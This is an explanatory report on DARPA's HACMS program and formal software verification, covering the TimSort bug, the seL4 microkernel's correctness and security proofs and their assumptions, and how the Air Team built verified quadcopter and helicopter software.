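# DARPA's HACMS program and verified software as a precedent for defense-funded AI assurance

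## What was HACMS, and what does it mean to verify software?

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2012 to 2017. Its contractors tried to make a quadcopter, a helicopter and several ground vehicles resistant to hacking. They mainly used mathematical proof to show that critical parts of the software were free of certain kinds of flaw, which engineers ordinarily look for by testing. On its program page, *HACMS*, DARPA described the goal as technology for building high-assurance cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by computers). Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. For HACMS, the properties were functional correctness, safety and security.

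By 2012, attacks on cars had made the need for HACMS clear. In 2011 the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage replaced all the software in a car without touching it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by three people who managed HACMS, describes the attack at length. One of the four ways in was a doctored song that played normally on a PC but overran a memory buffer in the car's CD player, letting the attackers run their own code. The usual defenses for office computers are poorly suited to such machines. Antivirus software mostly catches flaws that someone already knows about, and a patch for a vehicle may require lengthy re-testing or even a recall. Kathleen Fisher made this case to prospective contractors in the February 2012 briefing *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, where the proposed alternative was to build software without the flaws.

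### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification defines precisely, in logic, what the system must or must not do.

A sorting routine, which puts a list of numbers in order, is a common classroom example. The version in the online textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then slips the first number into its proper place. What should the specification be? "The output is in ascending order" sounds right but is too weak, since a routine that threw away its input and returned an empty list would pass. The textbook therefore has two requirements for a routine *f*, and they must hold for every list *l*:

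- *f*(*l*) is in ascending order;
- *f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l*, that is, it has the same numbers, each as many times as before.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. Suppose the routine correctly sorts every list of *n* numbers. Given a list of *n* + 1, it sets one number aside, sorts the other *n*, which it does correctly by assumption, and then inserts the number it set aside. A short separate proof shows that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list in order and loses nothing. So the routine also sorts every list of *n* + 1 numbers. Since it sorts lists of length zero, it also sorts lists of length one, then two, and so on for every length.

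Testing cannot check every possible input. A list of ten 32-bit numbers can take 2^320 different values, about 10^96, and a test suite samples only a handful of them. This hardly matters for insertion sort, which is very simple, but it mattered a good deal for TimSort, the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that TimSort runs on billions of devices.

TimSort cuts its input into stretches that are already in order, keeps a stack of their lengths, and merges them. Its design requires each length on the stack to exceed the sum of the next two. If this rule holds, the lengths grow so fast that a short stack is enough for even a huge array, and Java's developers had reserved memory on that basis. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that the rule always held, but found that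 it did not. For example, if the stack is 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the routine merges 25 and 20 into 45. The top three lengths then satisfy the rule, so the routine stops, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45. The team then built an array of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places on the stack where Java had reserved 40, and the sort crashed. Java's developers had already tried to fix a bug in the same part of the code.

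The repairs that followed show the value of machine checking. The team offered two. Python's developers chose the one that restored the rule, as the team had proved with a verification tool in more than two million inference steps. Java's developers kept the old algorithm and reserved more memory, relying on a pen-and-paper argument from the same team that contained a mistake. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) identified the mistake and gave an input that needs 50 places, where Java now had 49.

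Even the machine-checked proof covers only the properties in its specification. It shows that the repaired TimSort always finishes without crashing, but not that the output is sorted.

A proof is limited by its assumptions in the same way. As Fisher's briefing described it, the guarantee HACMS sought was that a program meets its specification *when* its hardware and environment match their descriptions. CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions), illustrates the limit. Its author, Xavier Leroy, had proved it correct, yet in 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported bugs in it after testing many compilers with random programs. According to Fisher and her co-authors, the bugs were in an input stage that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. About six years of processor time turned up no wrong code in the part that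 the proof did cover, while every other compiler tested had errors there. A proof reduces but never eliminates what engineers call the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for a given security property to hold.

### From type checkers to proof assistants

Verification tools vary widely in how much effort they take and what they can establish. Type systems, which are built into many programming languages, take the least effort. They automatically reject programs that mix up kinds of data, and they work on any amount of code, but they guarantee only simple things. Static analyzers take a little more effort and can establish a little more. Facebook's Infer, for example, examines a proposed code change in under ten minutes and can rule out two common faults, null-pointer errors and resource leaks.

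A model checker goes further by automatically searching the possible behaviors of a model for a violation of a property. Engineers at Amazon Web Services adopted one because testing was missing subtle errors in the design of their distributed systems. But the number of behaviors to search grows very quickly as a system gets larger, particularly when many things happen at once.

The most labor-intensive tools are proof assistants, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, in which people write proofs and the computer checks each step. They can establish functional correctness, which means that the code does only what its specification allows. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for proof assistants at around 100,000 lines of code, with PhD-level experts doing the work. They also cited a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide in formal methods,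 the general name for this family of techniques.

HACMS drew on tools from all along this range. The attempt looked feasible in 2012 partly because solvers had become much faster. Many verification questions come down to finding values that make a very long true-or-false formula true, and solvers are the programs that search for those values. When researchers ran a decade of contest-winning solvers on the same computer, the best from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. DARPA could also point to two finished examples, CompCert and the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the smallest part of an operating system that must run with full hardware privileges, and an Australian team had proved seL4 correct in 2009. Fisher and her co-authors say these two examples were crucial to the decision to fund the program.

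### How DARPA ran the program

DARPA was founded in 1958, partly in response to the launch of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. It has no laboratories and instead funds research by others, mostly companies (62% of the money in fiscal year 2020) and universities (18%), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). About 100 program managers run the work, each serving a term of three to five years. A manager devises a program, chooses the researchers without being bound by peer review, and sets milestones in advance. The manager can end a project that misses its milestones if the agency's leadership agrees. DARPA usually funds an idea for three to five years, long enough to find out whether it works. Others are responsible for turning it into a product. In defense, the move from research into products, procurement or fielded systems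 is called "transition".

Fisher's plan for HACMS followed this pattern. It had three 18-month phases and divided the work among vehicle makers, researchers on operating systems, researchers on control software, integrators who would put the pieces together, and a red team, meaning professional testers hired to attack a system to measure its security. At the end of every phase, the others had to hand working vehicles to the red team. DARPA can make contractors compete and drop the weaker ones between phases, but it announced that it would not evaluate the HACMS teams against each other and did not expect to cut any. That choice made sense because one group's proofs had to fit together with another group's code.

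Work began in August 2012 and ended with final demonstrations in April 2017. The best-documented part is that of the Air Team, whose project had the name SMACCM (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models). It had five members:

| Member | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins, an avionics company | Combining proofs about components into proofs about the whole vehicle |
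| University of Minnesota | The same, jointly with Rockwell Collins |
| Galois, a software company | Flight-control code |
| NICTA, an Australian research institute, later Data61 | Operating systems, including seL4 |
| Boeing | The helicopter, and problems from real aircraft |

SMACCM cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of the Australian group Trustworthy Systems. That figure covers only the Air Team. A separate Ground Team worked on a robot and a heavy army truck, and other contractors had their own agreements. The Air Team's funding came to about $4 million a year, roughly a tenth of one percent of DARPA's annual spending.

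Each team worked on two vehicles, one open and one restricted. The Air Team's open vehicle was a hobbyist quadcopter, which every researcher in the program could inspect and modify. Its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Only people with organizational ties to the helicopter had access to it. Researchers developed their techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. DARPA did not ask the groups working on operating systems and control software for security clearances. This arrangement let an Australian institute and several universities do central parts of a US military project, and it produced quadcopter code that anyone could download.

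### Safety, security and general use

Safety means that no accidents happen, and security means that no attack succeeds. The same software may need both, but engineers judge them against different threats. Safety engineers have traditionally assumed random, independent failures, while security engineers must assume an intelligent, informed adversary who can steer a system into the state in which it fails. The TimSort bug illustrates the difference. Auger and colleagues rate the remaining Java crash as very unlikely, and they are surely right for arrays that arise by chance, but someone who has read their paper can deliberately build an array that causes the crash.

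The two aims sometimes conflict. At the start of HACMS, the red team took control of the hobbyist quadcopter in mid-flight. This did not surprise the program's managers, who guessed that the manufacturer had cared more about making sure someone could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out.

Proof is attractive for guarding against both accidents and attacks, because a statement about every input includes the inputs an attacker would choose. But a proof depends on its assumptions. An assumption that fails once in a billion flights may be good enough against accidents, but an attacker will look for a way to make it fail. HACMS assumed that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but could not touch the vehicle. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

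Some of the program's work was about physical safety. *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report to the sponsor, describes proving that a robot under a given controller will not run into an obstacle. In a live demonstration, a ground robot stopped in time, while a separate check guarded against forged GPS signals.

A method counts as general-purpose safety science if people outside defense can use it, and can use it to verify properties that the military did not commission. The funder's motive is irrelevant. A hardened autopilot would not qualify if Boeing kept its code and proofs private. If Boeing published them, other drone builders would benefit, but the proofs would still cover only that autopilot. A tool that can prove that an insulin pump delivers the right dose would qualify, even if the military had paid to develop it for an army helicopter.

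DARPA planned to distribute the program's tools widely to commercial as well as defense developers, and Fisher promised in her briefing that the "techniques will apply to other domains". By 2017 she and her co-authors hoped for what they called a virtuous cycle, in which military buyers would start to demand proofs of correctness, companies would acquire the skills to win those contracts, and they would then use those skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. But they had a stake in the program, and a plan to share tools is weak evidence that anyone adopted them.

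HACMS therefore bears on two questions. The first is whether it shows that military demand produces general-purpose safety science, or whether the military was a well-funded customer for science that already existed. The second is whether similar methods can work on learned systems, such as neural networks, whose behavior comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer.

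## What does the proof of the seL4 microkernel establish?

An operating-system kernel runs with full hardware privileges, so no other part of the machine can limit the damage from even a single bug in it. Linux and other mainstream systems run device drivers, file systems and network code inside the kernel. seL4 runs these as ordinary programs outside it, which keeps the kernel to about 10,000 lines of C, roughly a thousandth of the usual size. Without this reduction, a proof would not have been feasible. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

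Only a few mechanisms remain in the kernel. It switches the processor between threads, which are separate sequences of instructions. It sets up address spaces, which determine what memory a program can access. It passes messages between threads and delivers interrupts, the signals devices send when they need servicing. Its only device driver is for the timer.

### Capabilities

A thread can compute freely in its own memory, but for nearly anything else it must present a capability, an unforgeable token that combines a reference to one object with a set of rights over it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes six system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. Five require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor. To stop another thread, a program needs a capability to that thread. To send a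 message, it needs a send capability to an endpoint, a kind of port, and the recipient needs a receive capability to the same endpoint.

Programs cannot forge capabilities because the kernel keeps them in its own memory, and a program can refer to one only by the number of its position in that program's collection. If a program makes up a number, it gets either a capability it already holds or an error. A program that holds a capability can derive a copy with the same or fewer rights, give the copy to another program, and revoke it later.

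Memory follows the same rule. When the machine starts, seL4 sets aside a fixed amount for itself and gives the first program capabilities to all the rest. Creating a thread or an address space takes some memory for the kernel's records, and the program requesting the object must supply it by converting, or "retyping", free memory of its own. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and no program can deprive another of memory by making the kernel allocate more.

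### Proof by refinement

The central theorem is that the C code is functionally correct. Klein and colleagues proved it by refinement, a method that is easiest to follow on a much smaller program.

Suppose a kernel had only one job, handing out free memory frames (blocks of a fixed size). Its specification could describe the state as a set *F* of free frames, with two operations:

- *allocate*: if *F* is not empty, return any frame in *F* and remove it from the set; otherwise return an error;
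- *release f*: add frame *f*, which must be in use, to *F*.

A real program would more likely keep a linked list *L*, in which each free frame holds the address of the next. The code allocates a frame by taking the first one off the list and releases a frame by putting it at the front.

A relation *R* connects the two descriptions. *R*(*L*, *F*) holds when the list *L* ends, no frame is on it twice, and its frames are exactly the members of *F*. The proof must show that *R* holds at the start and that every step of the code preserves it. If *R*(*L*, *F*) holds and the code goes from *L* to *L*′, the specification must allow a step that gives the caller the same answer and goes from *F* to some *F*′ for which *R*(*L*′, *F*′) holds.

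Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the set is {3, 7, 9}. The code returns frame 7 and leaves the list 3, 9. The specification allows any of the three frames, and choosing 7 leaves the set {3, 9}, so the list and the set still agree. The same reasoning works for a list of any length. The first frame on the list must be in the set, because *R* held before, and removing it from both keeps their contents the same, provided the list has no duplicates. If 7 had been on the list twice, one copy would remain after the set had lost it.

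Since *R* holds at the start and every step preserves it, by induction the specification allows every run of the code. Any property that holds in every run of the specification, such as "no frame belongs to two programs at once", therefore holds for the code too. Such properties are far easier to prove about the specification's sets than about the code's pointers.

The release step is harder. If a program releases frame 3 when 3 is already free, the code puts it on the list a second time, and the kernel may later give the same frame to two programs. To rule this out, the proof needs an invariant, a property that holds in every state the system can reach. This one must guarantee that no caller releases a free frame, which depends on all the code that calls *release*. Most of the work on seL4 went into proving invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150, and matching the specification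 to the detailed design took at most a fifth of the effort at that stage.

seL4 has close counterparts to both halves of the toy. The kernel must remember which capabilities derive from which, so that it can revoke them. The specification has a tree for this purpose, and the design has a doubly linked list. The specification also leaves choices open, as *allocate* does. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, whereas the code searches a set of queues in order of priority.

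The seL4 proof has two stages. The first connects the specification to a detailed design, which the team wrote as a working prototype in Haskell and then translated automatically into Isabelle/HOL. The second connects that design to the C code. Together they establish a single theorem. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The theorem covers hostile programs as well as well-behaved ones, because the model lets a user program change any memory it can reach in any way and call the kernel with any arguments.

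If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. *seL4 Proofs*, a page by the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, adds that the theorem rules out common kinds of error in the kernel, including buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and memory leaks. A doctored song like the one that compromised the car's CD player in 2011 could still overrun a buffer in a music player running on seL4, but not one in the kernel itself.

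### From a correct kernel to isolated programs

Code can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification is flawed. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues report in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that an earlier proof had exposed a few violations of access control in seL4's specification, which a proof that the code matched the specification could not have found. The violations came from rights that made little sense, such as "read-only" capabilities to threads, and the team removed those rights.

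The team therefore went on to prove that the specification has the security properties people expect of a kernel. The refinement proof extended these results to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that working on the specification cut the effort by at least a factor of ten.

These theorems are about a policy, which is a diagram of what each component may do to the others. For example, a car might have two components running on seL4. *A* is a music player, and *B* draws the dashboard, including the speedometer. *A* can write song titles to one shared page of memory, which *B* can only read, and *A* can signal *B* that a new title is there. The policy allows no other interaction between them. Suppose an attacker takes complete control of *A*.

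Integrity limits what *A* can change. Let *s* be the state of the system before a kernel call made on *A*'s behalf, and *s*′ the state after it. The theorem is that the policy permits *A* to make every change between *s* and *s*′. The attacker can change the player and the shared page, and can wake the dashboard with a signal. But the private memory where *B* keeps the car's speed is the same in *s*′ as in *s*, whatever code *A* runs.

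That covers a single call. Authority confinement extends the result to later calls. If all the authority in *s* lies within the policy, so does all the authority in *s*′, so *A* cannot use one call to acquire a capability outside the policy and the next to exploit it. The policy still applies at the next call, and integrity holds again, for as long as the system runs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of HACMS by seL4's developers, makes the same argument with two components linked by an endpoint.

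The policy must not give an untrusted component control over another or let capabilities pass between separate components in messages. A trusted component may need more authority than this, for example to restart the others, but then someone has to verify separately that it does not abuse that authority. The theorems also do not guarantee that *B* is correct. If the dashboard mishandles a very long song title, the attacker can exploit that error through the shared page. Isolation ensures that the permitted channel is the only way in, so the engineers know which code to examine.

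Confidentiality is harder to define, because reading data doesn't change it. If *A* had learned the car's speed, a comparison of *s* with *s*′ would show only that *A*'s own data had changed. The team therefore used a form of non-interference, which compares two runs. The runs start from states that look identical to *A* but have different speeds in *B*'s private memory, and the system takes one step from each. If the resulting states still look identical to *A*, the step revealed nothing about the speed. The team proved that this holds with any component as the observer in place of *A*, and for every such pair of states. If the running component is permitted to send information to the observer, the two starting states must also agree on that component's data.

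Code can refine its specification and still violate non-interference. In the toy example, the specification lets *allocate* return any free frame. Code that returned an even-numbered frame when some secret bit was 1 and an odd-numbered one when it was 0 would satisfy that specification while leaking the secret. For the confidentiality proof, Klein and colleagues replaced every such choice in the specification that programs could observe with the choice the code actually makes, then repaired the functional correctness proof to fit.

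They also had to change the kernel's scheduler. The original could let one component's activity affect when another ran, which is a flow of information. The new one switches between groups of threads, called domains, on a fixed timetable, and confidentiality holds only between domains, not between arbitrary threads. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel, so each domain's share of time could not change while the system ran. The proof company Proofcraft (2026) then added and verified a way to load timetables at run time, so a system can use one for starting up and another for normal operation. In 2014, all interrupts except the timer's also still had to be off, and device drivers had to check repeatedly whether their device needed attention.

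### From C to machine code

Processors run machine code, so seL4's C code must first be compiled. The usual compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may have bugs. It may also interpret ambiguous C differently from the model in the proof.

The team first compiled the verified kernel with CompCert, a verified compiler, but the kernel crashed. The cause was the scripts that lay out the compiled code in memory, not an error in either proof. The scripts relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee, and this was easy to fix. A more serious obstacle was that kernel programmers deliberately break the C standard in places, for instance by treating a number as a memory address. As the team understood it, CompCert's guarantee covers only programs that obey the standard.

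So the team checked GCC's output instead. An automatic tool derives what each function's machine code does from a mathematical model of the processor's instructions, which researchers had tested extensively against real Arm chips. It then tries to prove that the machine code does only what the C function does. With GCC's milder optimization setting, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly. With the stronger setting, which made most kernel operations noticeably faster, it had worked for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Where the check succeeds, users no longer need to trust the compiler, but they do need to trust the checking tool.

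### What "proved correct" leaves out

To call seL4 "proved correct" is to claim that its behavior stays within a particular specification as long as a list of assumptions is true. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out that list. The main items are:

- The hardware works as the model describes. Radiation can break this assumption, and so can Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by accessing neighboring cells very rapidly.
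- About 340 lines of assembly code, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and control the hardware directly, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. The model leaves out caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, and treats the operations that clear them as having no effect on the kernel's behavior.
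- No device overwrites the kernel. Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so their drivers need verification too. Some machines have a unit, the IOMMU, that restricts such devices, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified configuration takes it into account.

The security theorems also assume that the system starts in a state that matches its policy. seL4 has a program that reads a description of the intended setup and configures the system to match. The team proved the program's design correct, but not its C code.

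A false assumption in the formal model can mislead engineers. The model assumes that an interrupt the kernel has switched off never arrives, but on one development board such interrupts arrived often. Under the model, code to handle them is useless, so an engineer who trusted the proof without checking the board would have had good reason to delete that code. The remedy is to add the fault to the model and prove the theorem again.

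Experience suggests that defects are most likely to lie in what the proof assumes. The seL4 Foundation reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional defect in the verified code, while developers have found small defects in every unverified category, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but the code and proofs are public, and a functional defect in the verified code would be a notable find.

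The prover could be wrong as well. Isabelle/HOL is built so that only a small core has to be right for its proofs to be sound, and a separate small program can recheck them. The Foundation considers an error in the prover much less likely than a false assumption about the hardware.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality proof has a gap, which its creators have acknowledged from the start, because its model does not include how long anything takes. Programs that share a processor usually share its caches. Suppose the music player fills the cache with its own data and waits while the dashboard runs. The dashboard's reads push some of that data out. When the player runs again, it can time its own reads, and the slow ones show which parts of the cache the dashboard used. If that pattern depends on a secret, the secret leaks even though the player read only memory it was allowed to read.

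This does not contradict the theorem, since the two runs in the definition can look identical to the player in every respect the model includes. Integrity is unaffected, because an attacker can use timing to learn information but not to change it. The gap may matter little for an autopilot unless the machine also holds cryptographic keys.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales are working on a remedy called time protection, in which the operating system prevents one program's activity from affecting another's timing, just as it already keeps their memory separate. The verification is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a September talk (Sison 2026), still lists formalizing and proving that seL4's new communication mechanisms enforce time protection among the next steps.

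### What holds on which processor

Each proof applies to one configuration of the kernel on one type of processor. The 2009 proof was for 32-bit Arm chips, and that version still has the most complete set of theorems. The table shows the best-covered configuration of each kind in late 2026.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
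| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Several processor cores | No | No | No | No |

*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates seL4's functional correctness proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, to June 2020 and the other three results to 2021. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the machine code provably matches the C code on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. On 64-bit Arm and x86, users still have to trust the compiler.

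Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on August 21, 2026. This version of the kernel can host complete guest operating systems and supports floating-point arithmetic. Both features keep data in physical registers, and the data may stay there when the processor switches from one program to another (Barry, 2026). The proof has to establish that the next program cannot read that data, a problem that did not arise in the earlier security proofs. Work on verified initialization for 64-bit Arm has only begun.

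The mixed-criticality configuration is for machines on which vital and less important tasks share a processor. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds each time. If the loop had top priority, it would shut out everything else for those 20 milliseconds, and the machine might lose network packets. If the network driver had priority instead, a faulty driver could keep the control loop from running. seL4 solves this by giving the driver a budget, say 2 microseconds in every 10, which the kernel enforces. On June 29, 2026, Proofcraft announced a proof of functional correctness for this configuration on RISC-V, and it will next adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm.

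The security theorems do not yet extend to this version, so an engineer who needs both enforced time budgets and proved confidentiality cannot get them from one verified kernel. Guaranteed deadlines also require an upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Researchers published such a limit in 2011 for an older Arm chip, but *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that the analysis became unusable around 2017. Its software no longer had a maintainer, and there was no reliable data on how long each instruction takes. Sillitoe is rebuilding the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V.

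Every theorem in the table applies to a kernel running on a single core, although most modern processors have several. When two cores run kernel code at once, their steps can interleave in very many ways, and a proof has to allow for all of them. The project avoids this by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion of the proofs for this arrangement for the third quarter of 2028.

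## How were the HACMS quadcopter and helicopter built?

seL4 can keep components apart, but engineers still have to decide what the components are, which of them may communicate, and what each one must do. The Air Team worked this out first on the SMACCMcopter, its modified hobby quadcopter, and then on the Unmanned Little Bird. The contractors' own account is Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The quadcopter began as an IRIS+ from the company 3D Robotics. The Little Bird is 32 feet long and weighs 4,700 pounds, and on test flights it carried a safety pilot who could switch off its autonomy.

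Both aircraft have two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and keeps the vehicle stable. The mission computer exchanges messages with the ground station, directs the flight plan and runs the camera. A quadcopter does not need two computers, and the first SMACCMcopter had only one processor. The team added the second to match the helicopter.

| | SMACCMcopter | Unmanned Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
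| Mission computer | Arm processor, seL4 | x86 processor (original hardware), seL4 |
| Flight computer | Arm microcontroller, eChronos | PowerPC processor, VxWorks |
| Link between them | CAN bus, as in cars | Dedicated Ethernet |
| Untrusted part | Linux with camera and Wi-Fi software | Linux with camera software |
| Original mission software | None | 87,000 lines of C++ |
| Original flight software | ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot | 20,000 lines of C |

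When considering attacks, the team assumed that an authorized user should be allowed to order anything, even a crash, because a military operator might have a reason to destroy the aircraft. It also assumed that anyone can jam a radio, so no design can guarantee that commands arrive. The team could still require the aircraft to ignore unauthorized commands and to follow a planned routine if it loses contact with the ground.

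For such a requirement to hold on a real aircraft, it must follow from the design, each component must behave as the design specifies, the operating system must restrict components to the connections in the design, and the finished software must match the design. The team had different tools for each of these conditions.

### Checking the design

The team described each aircraft in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an industry standard for embedded systems. An AADL model lists the processors, memory, threads and connections, but treats each software component as a black box. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model of the quadcopter's flight software had more than 7,000 lines and 35 threads, and represented over 50,000 lines of C.

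A tool called AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment) then checked how the components behave together. Engineers give each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Suppose that, on a simplified mission computer, a command travels from the radio to a decryption component, then to the mission manager, which directs the flight plan, and finally to the flight computer. The aim is that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer, meaning commands that have passed the decryption component's check. The contracts might be:

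| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Nothing | Nothing |
| Decryption | No other component can read the key | Every command it sends has passed the check |
| Mission manager | Every command it receives has passed the check | Every command it sends is one it has received |
| Flight computer | Every command it receives has passed the check | It acts on every command it receives |

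The model also specifies how the components connect. The mission manager gets commands only from the decryption component, and the flight computer gets them only from the mission manager.

AGREE must show that every component's assumption holds, given the guarantees of the other components and what the engineers assume about the outside world. The radio guarantees nothing, because an attacker can transmit anything, but the proof works without a guarantee from it. The mission manager's assumption holds because its only source of commands is the decryption component, which sends only commands that have passed the check. If the flight computer receives a command *c*, it must have come from the mission manager, which sends only commands it has already received. The mission manager must have received *c* from the decryption component, so *c* passed the check. The flight computer's assumption,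 which is the property the engineers wanted to prove, therefore holds. AGREE uses induction over time to extend this proof to flights of any length.

If an engineer connected the camera software directly to the flight computer, the proof would fail. AGREE would produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which an unchecked command reaches the flight computer.

This reasoning is fast because it ignores the components' internals. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) compared analysis with and without contracts on a drug infusion pump. When the model checker treated the pump as a single model, it had proved only 12 of 19 properties after more than an hour. With contracts, the analysis took 4 minutes and 33 seconds. While writing the contracts, engineers also found some errors as soon as they translated English requirements into logic,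 and they discovered that some requirements were impossible for any component to meet.

On the Little Bird, the team applied AGREE to STANAG 4586, a NATO protocol that lets several ground stations share one aircraft. A station might be allowed to point the camera but not to change the route. The team modeled the protocol and verified that the aircraft does not act on a message from a station that lacks the necessary level of control.

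But AGREE's conclusion depends on the quality of the contracts, and someone has to show by other means, such as model checking or testing, that each component satisfies its contract. The conclusion also doesn't cover an attacker who has taken over the ground station and can send properly authenticated commands. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) address an attacker who controls both the ground station and some of the onboard software. They add run-time monitoring to seL4's isolation.

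Some evidence, such as the reasons for trusting an encryption algorithm, is hard to express as a contract, so the team built Resolute, which assembles an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims and small claims support larger ones. One of its rules defines when a component "only receives messages that pass Decrypt". Each connection into the component must either carry only sensor data, or be safe from alteration and come from the decryption component or another component that satisfies the same rule. Resolute starts at the motor controller and works backward along the connections. In one version of the model, it flagged a safety controller that could send messages to the vehicle without going through decryption.

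The real quadcopter's data flowed in loops, so a tool following this rule would never have finished. The team replaced the rule with one that finds every component a message can reach before decryption, then checks that the motor controller is not among them.

Resolute cannot check whether a rule is sensible, and Gacek and colleagues leave that to expert review. Under another of their example rules, a program's memory counts as protected if the model gives its operating system as "seL4". The argument therefore relies on the kernel's proof only through that name, and an engineer has to make sure that the proof covers the kernel on board.

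### Writing the components

C and C++, the usual languages for flight software, allow the memory errors that attackers exploit. Galois therefore designed Ivory, a language that compiles to C but prevents most of these errors. Arrays have a fixed length, pointers can never be null, and programs cannot do arithmetic on pointers or request new memory while running. Ivory also rejects unsafe type conversions, such as storing a 16-bit number in 8 bits without specifying what to do if it does not fit.

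Elliott, Pike and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Ivory* that Ivory is embedded in Haskell, a high-level language whose type checker enforces Ivory's rules. Following such strict rules could be tedious, but programmers can use Haskell to generate Ivory code. For example, Galois wrote the quadcopter's Kalman filter, which estimates the aircraft's position and motion from noisy sensor readings, as a few matrix operations. The tools turned these into C that looked much like what an expert would write by hand.

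A companion language, Tower, describes the tasks that run at the same time and the channels between them. Tower uses this description to produce both the C code that connects the tasks and an AADL model for the analysis tools, so the model stays up to date when programmers change the code.

Hickey, Pike and colleagues report in *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* that Galois wrote a full autopilot in under two engineer-years. About 10,000 lines of source generated about 50,000 lines of C, including the control laws, encrypted communications and device drivers. Fisher and colleagues report that the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code at the end of Phase 1, when it could hold its altitude and heading and do about 80% of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints.

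The proof of seL4 took far more work per line, but it established far more. Ivory ensures that a program does not corrupt memory, which rules out a large class of attacks, but it does not ensure that the program does the right thing. An Ivory decryption component that accepted every message would be memory-safe but would break the contract on which the AGREE argument depends. Proofs of what Ivory programs do were possible but rare. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final technical report, describes a formal proof that a light-blinking program written in Ivory and Tower behaves correctly.

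### The operating systems and the build tool

seL4 ran on both mission computers. The quadcopter's flight computer was too small for it and ran eChronos, a real-time operating system from the same Australian group. A real-time system has to run each task on time, and Trustworthy Systems reports that the group proved properties of the eChronos code by model checking. But eChronos is for microcontrollers without memory protection, so it cannot isolate tasks as seL4 does. Ivory had to make up for this, since memory-safe tasks do not overwrite each other's data.

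The Little Bird's flight computer needed VxWorks, a commercial real-time system that nobody had formally verified. The contractors accepted this because the flight computer connected to the outside world only through the mission computer. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes the flight computer's security depend entirely on the mission computer.

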